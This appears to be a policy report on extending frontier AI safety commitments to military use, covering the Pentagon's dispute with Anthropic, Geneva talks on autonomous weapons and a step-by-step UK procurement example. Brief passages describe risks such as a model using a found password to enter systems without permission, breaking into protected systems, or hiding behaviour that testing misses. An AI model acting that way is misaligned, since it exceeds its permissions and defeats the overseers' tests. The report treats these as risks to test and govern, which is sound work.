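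Winning in court might not bring back much of Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Michael said in June that the removal was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. A government lawyer later gave 30 September as the completion date, Outlook Business reported in *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

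### What other suppliers accepted

Much less is public about the terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted. The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

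Of the four companies' contracts for classified networks, only OpenAI's was among the documents. The Intercept was still waiting for the others in September, so nobody outside the government and the companies can properly compare the contracts. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse. That request concerns the model's training, which an "any lawful use" clause doesn't automatically change.

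OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was criticising a rival hours after losing the customer, so this is weak evidence about what the layer does. Google and xAI are harder still to judge. In January, Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones, and one of the memorandum's projects covers both Grok and Google's Gemini.

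Given the memorandum's deadline, new contracts with all three companies should now contain the "any lawful use" clause, but their other terms could still differ in important ways. One company might keep the right to withdraw if the Pentagon broke the law, or supply a model that still refused some requests. Another might promise to retrain its model whenever a refusal interfered with the Pentagon's work.

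### Whether the law is enough of a limit

The Pentagon argues that elected governments and the law should decide how armed forces use a model, because Pentagon officials answer to the president and Congress and a company's executives are not accountable to voters. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, adds that a military that depends on a model faces uncertainty if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

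As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because a crew with less than 30 seconds to stop an incoming missile wouldn't have time to call. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the policy gave the company no technical means of stopping anyone.

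The argument from elected government is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". The argument is a weaker reason for a designation that reaches other companies' products. The best case for such a designation is that a contractor might build Claude into a system and bring Anthropic's limits in with it. The Washington majority thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use by every contractor. The Pentagon could instead have required contractors to use only components without such limits, which would have treated every supplier alike.

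"Any lawful use" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first, and if the programme is secret, a judge might never review their decision. An elected Congress wrote the statutes, but the clause mostly gives power to the executive officials who interpret them.

Anthropic argues against surveillance on the grounds that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. If an agency may lawfully buy the location records of a million phones, ten analysts could follow a few hundred of the owners, but a model could write a daily report on every one of them without any new law authorising it. This is a strong argument for Congress to act, but a weaker one for a company to fill the gap, because another company could use the same reasoning to forbid something that most voters want. Anthropic's limit also protects only Americans, while its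 policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so it would do little to reassure an ally's citizens.

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons rested mainly on its knowledge of Claude, which it said couldn't yet do this work reliably enough given how serious a mistake could be. That argument is close to the Pentagon's own principle of reliability, and it fits what two judges said at the Washington hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". The judges offered this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason to keep Claude away from weapons that fire without human approval.

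Still, a supplier doesn't have enough evidence to support a ban on all lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic knows how Claude tends to fail, but it hasn't tested Claude in every weapon the Pentagon might build. The two sides could have agreed to allow autonomous use once a particular system passed an independent operational test. This would have kept the decision with the government and based it on evidence. It would also have let the limit expire as models improved, which seems to fit an objection based on what "today's technology" can do.

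Neither of Anthropic's limits comes from the Seoul commitments, so the best-known dispute over a supplier's limits concerned matters that the Seoul text leaves to each company.

### Checking compliance on a classified network

Anthropic couldn't have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting Anthropic's limits. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". If a unit used Claude to pick targets for drones that fired without approval, Anthropic would learn of it only if someone reported it.

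Asking questions was also risky. Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic gave the Washington court press reports that it had gone to Palantir with concerns about Claude's part in the January raid to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited an executive's questions as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working. A supplier that has no access to the logs and can't safely ask its partners has almost no way to discover a breach.

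Anthropic's lack of access also weakens the Pentagon's case, because the company couldn't switch Claude off in a battle. The remaining worry is that Anthropic could hide something in the next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it, though the tests might miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. That problem is real but applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

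A contractual limit may still have some effect even if nobody can verify compliance. It gives a military lawyer a reason to object and a whistleblower a specific term to cite, and it lets the supplier end the contract if a breach becomes public. The Pentagon fought hard to remove two limits that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, which suggests the Pentagon expected them to constrain its staff.

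A contract could allow verification without revealing secrets to the supplier. An official with a clearance, perhaps from the inspector general's office, could examine Claude Gov's risk scores and a sample of prompts, then tell the supplier only whether the customer had kept to the terms. This would work better for surveillance than for weapons, because surveillance prompts might themselves show that staff were compiling files on thousands of Americans. With weapons, the same request to identify vehicles in an image could come from a system in which an officer approves each strike or from one that fires by itself, so the inspector would also have to see the weapon's records.

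## Whether states could extend safety declarations to their armed forces

A contract binds only the company and the ministry that sign it. Governments could go further and jointly declare that their frontier AI commitments also cover the models their armed forces use, but they haven't done so. They discuss military AI in separate meetings, which produce their own texts with partly different signatories.

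### The military track

The broadest of these meetings are the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend. About 60 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" in the Netherlands in 2023, and about 60 the "Blueprint for Action" in South Korea in 2024. Only 35 endorsed "Pathways to Action" in Spain in early 2026, and neither the US nor China was among them, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

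None of these texts is enforceable, and a typical commitment is to use AI in line with international humanitarian law. It therefore seems unlikely that some 25 countries refrained from signing the latest text because its commitments were too demanding. Horowitz and Kahn blame politics, arguing that governments no longer sure of their relationship with the United States hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose.

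The American-led Political Declaration also depends on the US government's interest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the declaration's work helping less experienced countries use military AI responsibly.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. It has passed a resolution on military AI in general and several on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, 156 states voted for one of the latter, which asked for a draft text "with a view to future negotiation". That negotiation would take place under a different body, where every country has a veto.

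### The November 2026 weapons conference

That body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 its expert group had a mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the group's draft. The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the draft.

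Most of the governments there thought the laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Jurist reports that the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The US also proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

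*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, so their support for civilian AI safety evidently doesn't extend to weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording it reports are specific enough to be useful.

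| Stage | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

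The parties agreed to the last version. The expert group will work on the instrument through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body and guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

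The step looks like a small change from the group's old mandate. The experts may now write an instrument instead of the elements of one, but its legal force is still undecided, and any party can still block the result. Even a binding protocol would probably not cover much of the military use of frontier AI, because it would apply to autonomous weapons but not to decision-support systems.

### When rivals accept a limit

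The US and China have agreed on one limit. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). The statement came with no treaty or inspections, but Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) treats it as proof that major powers can agree on this subject.

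A simple inequality helps to explain why they could. A government gains from accepting a limit if:

p × b > c

The military value a state gives up by keeping the limit is c, what it gains if its rival keeps the limit too is b, and p is how much its accepting the limit raises the chance that the rival will too. For nuclear launch, c is close to zero, because neither leader wants to hand that decision to a machine, and b is enormous, because a rival's faulty software could start a nuclear war. The agreement is therefore worth making even if p is tiny.

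The same reasoning suggests that the agreement changed little, since both countries would probably have kept people in charge of a launch anyway. Its main value was to reassure each country about the other.

Drones are a much harder case. Suppose an enemy jams the radio link between drones and their pilots, so that only 20% of attacks succeed, while drones that can finish an attack without a pilot succeed 60% of the time. If these autonomous drones were banned, the army would make two-thirds fewer successful attacks, and it would have little reason to think the enemy was keeping the ban too.

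A newer understanding between the two countries appears to go further. On 20 November 2026, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Taken literally, the agreement is stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

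But in the fuller remarks quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". A single drone strike may not count as major, and if it doesn't, the limit would barely restrict either army. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding is decent evidence that both leaders find the principle acceptable, but it is poor evidence that either has accepted a constraint.

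### Three possible routes

Governments could extend the civilian AI safety summits to cover military use. Megivern, writing for the think tank Defense Priorities a month after the Seoul summit, called military AI "the elephant in the room" and argued that safety efforts would be ineffective without rules for it. Megivern's main example was Lavender, an AI program that Israel used in its campaign in Gaza.

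The best argument for extending safety declarations to the armed forces is that the military and the public often use the same model. Governments could declare that a company's safety framework, including its thresholds and its promise to withhold a model, also applies to versions the company supplies to their armed forces. This wouldn't require a new law of war, and it would extend the thresholds and the promise to defence more directly than any other route.

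It is also the least likely to happen soon. The US could hardly sign such a declaration while the Pentagon demands that its contracts allow "any lawful use", and the summits have moved away from severe risks. The UN's new scientific panel can't supply the evidence either, because its mandate covers only the non-military domain.

States could add clauses on frontier models to the military texts. A clause might require a state to know which general-purpose model a weapon contains, test that model for behaviour outside its task, and repeat the weapons review when the developer changes the model. The expert group in Geneva has two years of drafting ahead, so states could add such a clause to its text.

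Related proposals already have some support. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks that the draft's provisions on preventing harm throughout a system's lifecycle be given the same weight as its other provisions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants in the talks wanted negotiators to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability. These proposals apply to autonomous weapons whether or not they contain a frontier model, but an unpredictable model would be an obvious reason to fail a review.

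Clauses on decision-support systems would fit better in the REAIM texts and the Political Declaration because these cover military AI more broadly, though states can also ignore them more easily.

States could agree on **narrow confidence-building measures**, which make each side's conduct more predictable without limiting its weapons. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to lead on these measures through REAIM, whether or not the US and China take part. They think armed forces mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that talks about restrictions risk becoming detached from what those forces are doing.

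Others have proposed similar measures for the US and China. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a modest exchange of technical best practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. Chatham House suggests an AI hotline and talks on how to handle AI errors. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants working-level experts to discuss AI in nuclear operations.

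The US and China have moved slowly in this direction. China announced an AI dialogue after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but the US at first issued no similar statement, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

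Shared test methods would be a good subject for such a channel. Both armies could learn to run each crisis scenario with and without a deadline, and neither would have to reveal how its own model performed.

Incident notification requires more of states. Suppose an American patrol boat steered by AI strays into Chinese waters because its model misread a chart. An American officer could call within minutes to explain that nobody had ordered it there. The Chinese officer might not believe this, because a government would also blame the software after a deliberate probe. The explanation is more convincing if the boat then turns round, so notification works best when a force can still control its system.

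### The main objections

Governments fear that a limit will put them at a disadvantage. "No country wants to come second", as NPR puts it. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the Geneva conference. This kind of fear can also lead states to abandon limits they have already accepted. Most of the world joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave it because they thought they might need the mines.

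This objection is strong against banning a useful weapon but weak against sharing test methods, because an army that finds faults in its weapons can improve them. But a good test could also help a rival fix its drones, so governments would probably share methods for finding dangerous behaviour more readily than methods for improving accuracy.

Verification is harder for software than for missiles. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it can't show whether a drone waits for approval before it fires, and a software update could remove that step soon after an inspection. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, so a complete inspection system would have to reach far beyond armies.

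States have accepted rules without good verification before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors but still made biological weapons illegitimate, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. Negotiators could choose limits that can be observed from outside, such as how long an autonomous weapon may search an area or whether it may operate over a town. An observer might be able to time a drone's flight overhead without seeing its code. Test methods need no verification if each side benefits from using them. Some incident reports could also be checked, because a country will often know when an autonomous boat has strayed into its waters.

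The remaining worry is that stronger texts lose signatories. In the expert group, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades, while the US replied that states needed both quality and consensus (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The Geneva result supports Austria's argument, because the majority gave up nearly everything specific and still got no commitment on legal force. The fall from about 60 states to 35 at REAIM also shows that a mild text can lose support.

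Some campaigners therefore want negotiations outside the convention, as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported. States made the landmine treaty this way, without the US, Russia or China. The same approach could work for autonomous weapons, which many countries build and buy. But few countries develop frontier models, and a declaration without the US and China would leave out the home governments of most leading developers.

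The countries that did sign could still influence developers as customers. A developer might ignore one defence ministry that refused to buy a model unless the developer had assessed the risks of the military version. But it would have a commercial reason to comply if the ministries of all 35 countries that endorsed the Spanish text did the same, even if its own government never signed anything.

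## Applying the Seoul commitments to one defence system, step by step

Suppose the British defence ministry buys a frontier language model from an American company that signed the Seoul commitments. A headquarters runs the model on a closed network to summarise intelligence reports and propose targets to staff officers, who decide what to attack. Suppose too that the ministry has signed the commitments itself, which no defence ministry has done. Most of the rules in this invented case are real and come from JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

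| Step | Commitment | Principle it serves | Who acts | Document | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | VI | Responsibility | Ministry's buyers and the supplier | Contract listing permitted uses and each side's duties | The supplier forbids target proposals or withholds its risk assessment |
| Risk assessment | I | Human-centricity | Project team, using the supplier's results | Assessment of use and misuse | Nobody can assess a severe risk |
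| Setting limits | II | Bias and harm mitigation | Ministry, with outside advice | Dated list of thresholds and error limits | Nobody can devise a test for a limit |
| Adaptation | III | Reliability | Ministry's engineers | Record of training data and changed safeguards | Retraining removes a safeguard and nothing replaces it |
| Testing | I and IV | Reliability | Testers outside the project team | Report on the adapted model | A result exceeds a limit |
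| Legal review | None directly | Lawfulness (NATO) | Ministry's lawyers | Written opinion on each use | Officers wouldn't have time to verify targets |
| Fielding | IV, VI and VII | Responsibility and understanding | Senior official, then the receiving organisation | Signed approval and a public summary | Either refuses to accept the residual risk |
| Updates | I and V | Reliability | Supplier and the ministry's testers | Comparison of the old and new versions | The new version makes serious new errors |
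| Withdrawal | IV | Governability (NATO) | Commander and network staff | Withdrawal record and preserved logs | The staff can't work without the model |

### Splitting duties with the supplier

The contract has to list target proposals as a permitted use, because vague terms lead to disputes later. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a fictional tool called Raven Assist that a British defence organisation buys in a hurry to sort sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force. A contractor then connects it to another system, and its output contributes to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision, while the supplier replies that its ban was meant to prevent this kind of use.

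The headquarters could have a similar problem if someone connected the assistant's target list directly to an artillery unit's software. The contract should therefore specify where the output may go. It should also allow for foreseeable growth, since public procurement rules often limit how much the parties can change a contract after it is awarded.

A workable rule is to give each duty to whoever can see the problem and fix it. The supplier tests the original model for dangerous abilities and discloses its known weaknesses. The ministry controls the intelligence it adds, the model's permissions, and how officers check the proposals.

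The adapted model is harder to assign. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as the data, so the supplier's engineers may not be allowed to see how their model now behaves. The supplier could hand over its tests and lend a few cleared staff, and the ministry could run the tests. If the ministry refused this, the supplier's risk assessment would describe a model that the headquarters no longer uses, and the supplier couldn't honestly claim to have kept commitment I.

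The ministry can't transfer any of its legal duties to the supplier. The law of armed conflict binds the state, not the company that develops the software (Sari and Evans, 2026, *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*). A contract that makes the supplier "responsible" for bad target data mostly settles who pays, and the commander still has to verify the target. The company's employees could, however, be criminally liable for helping with a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions.

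### Assessing the risks and setting limits

JSP 936 already requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and after any material change. To keep commitment I, the team would also have to consider misuse unrelated to targets, such as a disloyal analyst asking the assistant how to get into a colleague's files. The supplier's results help here only if they cover a version with the same refusals as the one the team uses.

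The Ministry of Defence requires teams to document where all of an AI system's training and test data came from, but a frontier developer probably couldn't do this in full for a model trained on much of the public internet. JSP 936 allows "tailoring", in which a team that can't meet a requirement assesses and manages the additional risk instead. The assessment should openly record the unmet requirement as an exception.

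Under commitment II, the ministry would have to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. One example might be a model that finds a password during testing and uses it to enter a system without permission. The ministry also needs ordinary error limits, such as allowing no more than 1% of proposed targets to be civilian sites that the software has mistaken for military ones. A limit on mistakes doesn't conflict with proportionality the way a limit on civilian deaths would, because no military advantage can justify deliberately attacking a civilian site.

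JSP 936 suggests one way to choose the figure. When AI replaces human work, a team may argue that the AI is no riskier than the old method. That is a sensible benchmark, but the ministry would first have to measure how often its officers propose wrong targets without the model. It would also have to limit the number of proposals, since more proposals at the same accuracy mean more mistakes.

The ministry needs advice on its thresholds from people who aren't trying to acquire the system. The AI Security Institute could provide it, since it belongs to a different department. Another option is the panel on extreme risks from military AI that Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues proposed in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* (2022). They also wanted the ministry to decide some of its red lines in advance. Either body would need security clearances, and the ministry should have to record its reasons whenever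 it rejects their advice.

### Adapting and testing the model

The ministry's engineers retrain the model on intelligence reports and remove some of its refusals, since this headquarters needs an assistant that will discuss rocket launchers. They should list each refusal they remove, the reason, and the safeguard that replaces it. For instance, if the model will now discuss how to disable a power grid, they might restrict those questions to a few named analysts.

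The testers then look for dangerous abilities and ordinary errors in the adapted version. They shouldn't report to the head of the project. Whittlestone and colleagues recommend the "three lines" model from business, in which some people manage a risk, others oversee them, and a separate group provides independent assurance. Outside testers may be hard to find, though. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that a range of factors limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

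The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform where suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks. The ministry could use the platform to compare candidates before buying, but a test before purchase can't cover changes that the ministry makes afterwards.

### Legal review

Article 36 may not require a weapons review of the assistant. Sari and Evans argue that software which only informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack, and similar reasoning could apply here. But if other units struck the proposed targets without a commander first deciding to, the system would arguably become a method of attack. The ministry should review it anyway, because officers under pressure could drift close to that arrangement without anyone changing the software.

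The commander's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies in both cases. Sari and Evans examine a fictional system that recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. The commander can rely on the system if there is good reason to believe it meets the legal standard. Otherwise, the staff must check its output against other available information, which slows the process to human speed and makes the system much less useful.

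A partial solution is for the assistant to link each proposal to the original reports, so that officers spend their time reading the evidence instead of looking for it. The lawyers' opinion should also cover whether officers will have enough time to check each proposal. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and the headquarters plans to allow five, the process should stop there.

The ministry's lawyers would have little written guidance for this work. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the relevant part of JSP 936 but only three on law.

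### Approval and fielding

In the British system, the level of approval depends on the residual risk. The organisation running a project can approve a minor or moderate risk, but a major one needs oversight from across defence. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. A system that proposes targets would probably rank high on this scale. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the senior AI officer of the receiving organisation must also understand and accept the risk.

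JSP 936 has a rule close to commitment IV. If severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the ministry must halt deployment or development until it can manage the risk. This is stronger than the 2022 principles, which prevent only deployment. But the published directive doesn't specify how much risk counts as catastrophic. Commitment II would make officials decide that beforehand, whereas the directive lets them wait until they have seen the results and become attached to the system.

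### Testing again after an update

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task. A new architecture, a new operational setting or a change in the risks would count as material and need fuller testing. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often to go through full qualification each time.

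The distinction is useful, but it is based on what the engineers did, and even routine retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The ministry should run the same set of test cases after every update and use the results to decide how much more testing the update needs. A new base model from the supplier should always count as a material change.

This comparison needs to show which cases each version gets wrong, as well as the average error rate. Suppose the old and new versions each get 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, but seven of the new version's errors are ambulances that the old version recognised. The error rate is still 1%, yet the ministry should reject the update. The Ministry of Defence already requires testers to check both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because retraining can make a model lose abilities.

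The headquarters should keep the old version running until the new one passes. If the old version has a security flaw that must be fixed sooner, the headquarters could install the update and use it only for summaries until the testers finish.

Sometimes the danger becomes known without any update. Suppose the supplier discovers, a year after the sale, that the original model can break into well-protected systems. The supplier can't change the copy on the ministry's closed network, so the contract needs a procedure like a product recall. It would require the supplier to warn the ministry within a day and the ministry to estimate the residual risk again. If the ministry kept using the model with the risk above its threshold, it would be breaking its own promise under commitment IV.

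### Keeping the ability to replace a supplier

A ministry that depends on one model will find it hard to withdraw that model for safety reasons. When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to remove Anthropic's products, it gave its staff 180 days to do so.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes putting government-owned software between the model and its users. The software would convert every model's output to a common format and hold the rules, logs and approval steps, so the ministry could change models without rebuilding everything else. The paper's test for such a system is whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial.

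A common format could also hide differences between models. A target label of "probable" may be right 90% of the time with one model but only 60% with another. The backup therefore needs its own tests, and officers need practice with it.

Wei and Shu also want the state to control when a model refuses a request. Taken literally, that could remove safeguards the supplier relies on to keep commitment III. It would be better if the ministry set the rules for its missions and the supplier kept the refusals that concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, which no lawful target proposal requires.

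CSIS recommends depositing the model's weights and training data with a neutral third party in case the supplier fails or refuses access. If the ministry already holds the weights, another copy would mostly increase the risk of theft. The ministry would gain more from a contractual right to keep using the model for a year after the supplier leaves, along with the minimum notice period and named successor that CSIS also recommends.

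When the headquarters withdraws the model, its network staff should cancel the model's permissions and save the logs for investigators. They should also destroy the weights or store them securely, because the weights may contain traces of the classified reports used in training.

### A wartime waiver

In a war, somebody will eventually ask to use the model before testing is finished. JSP 936 has no separate wartime waiver, but a commander could probably use its provision on tailoring. It also states that ethical risks may require trade-offs with military needs. Neither provision sets an expiry date for exceptions, so an emergency exception could easily become permanent.

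A waiver should let the ministry act on less evidence without raising the limit. For ordinary errors, the ministry can make up for missing evidence by using the model less. 300 trials without a failure support an error rate below about 1%, while 60 support only a rate below about 5%. Suppose the headquarters normally accepts up to 100 proposals a day at the 1% limit, so that it expects at most about one wrong proposal a day. If an emergency leaves time for only 60 trials and none fails, it could accept 20 proposals a day and still expect no more than about one to be wrong.

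To reduce a severe risk, such as the model breaking into other systems, the ministry would have to restrict what the model can reach, because having officers use it less often wouldn't make it safe. For example, the ministry could let the model read only one set of reports and give it no passwords or outside connections.

British policy on safety law offers a precedent for an AI waiver. Where the armed forces are exempt from a safety law, the UK Ministry of Defence aims for results that are, as far as practicable, at least as good as the law requires. Under an AI waiver, the ministry could likewise replace each missing test with another form of protection.

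A government that expected to lose a war might ignore all this, and no voluntary text could stop it. The waiver is more useful in the usual case, where a commander is busy and the tests are inconvenient, because a minister who has to sign a dated document that expires in 30 days will probably ask whether the emergency is real.

### Illustrative wording

The following military versions of three commitments are the author's illustration. No government has proposed them.

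> II. Before testing a frontier model, the ministry will set the level at which each severe risk becomes intolerable, with advice from an outside body. It will give examples of what would exceed each level. It will not raise a level while assessing a model against it.

> IV. The ministry will field a frontier model only if it has assessed that every severe risk will stay below the level set for it. If no safeguard can achieve this, the ministry will stop developing the model. In an armed emergency, a minister may allow named uses for 30 days, renewable once, before testing is complete. Nobody may waive the risk levels, the law of armed conflict or the requirement that the model can be switched off.

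> VII. Each year the ministry will publish how many frontier models it has approved, refused, used under a waiver and withdrawn, unless publishing the figures would endanger an operation. Within 14 days of each decision, it will send the full record to a body outside the ministry that is cleared to read it. That body may report a breach to Parliament.

The ban on raising a level during an assessment is stricter than the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, which lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. A ministry needs the ban more than a company does because it can keep its reasons secret. For the same reason, the exception in the military version of commitment VII covers only the published figures, not the record sent to the outside body.

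The waiver's single renewal is the most doubtful part. If the testers hadn't finished after 60 days, the headquarters would have to stop using the model, even if it had never failed. In a long war that could lead to deaths, but with unlimited renewals the ministry would have little reason to complete the tests.

### What is new and what it would cost

Most of the paperwork already exists. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes the templates in the Defence AI Centre's practitioners' handbook. They include "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which cover the risks of the system around it. The ministry could add its thresholds and severe-risk results to these documents instead of creating separate ones.

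| Check the ministry already requires | What the commitments would add |
|---|---|
| Ethical risk assessment | A search for dangerous abilities unrelated to the task |
| Performance targets | Severe-risk thresholds, with examples, before testing starts |
| Approval by more senior people as residual risk rises | A level of risk that nobody may approve |
| Tests after updates and monitoring in service | Repeated tests for severe risks |
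| Evidence of the supplier's competence | Disclosure of the supplier's own thresholds and results |
| Annual assurance statements inside the ministry | Regular reports to the public and an outside body |

The left-hand column describes the rules, but practice lags behind them. A cover note to JSP 936 calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's report on the work of its senior AI officers, describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Seventeen defence organisations had appointed such officers, and the biggest challenge across all their statements was a shortage of suitably qualified staff. The report also warns that inconsistent contract terms and a lack of expertise could lead organisations to duplicate each other's work.

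Cost figures are scarce. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the point that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists a £17.5 million contract for technical support to the Defence AI Centre. Assurance is only one of several subjects the contract covers, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of checking one system.

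By a rough calculation, judging the model's test proposals after every monthly update would take nearly two full-time analysts. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to judge each of 1,000 proposals, one round takes 250 hours and a year of monthly rounds takes 3,000. If only a tenth of the model's answers changed with each update, the ministry could reuse earlier judgements and need only about 300 hours a year after the first round. Fully testing a backup model as well would roughly double either figure. The search for dangerous abilities would take fewer people, but they would need rarer skills, security clearances and access to the adapted model.

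Time may be the tighter constraint. According to CSIS, the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months is probably enough to agree thresholds and study the supplier's results, but not to retrain the model, test it and run exercises with a headquarters staff. The ministry would have to sign before it knew whether the model was acceptable, so the contract should let it cancel without a heavy penalty if the tests went badly.
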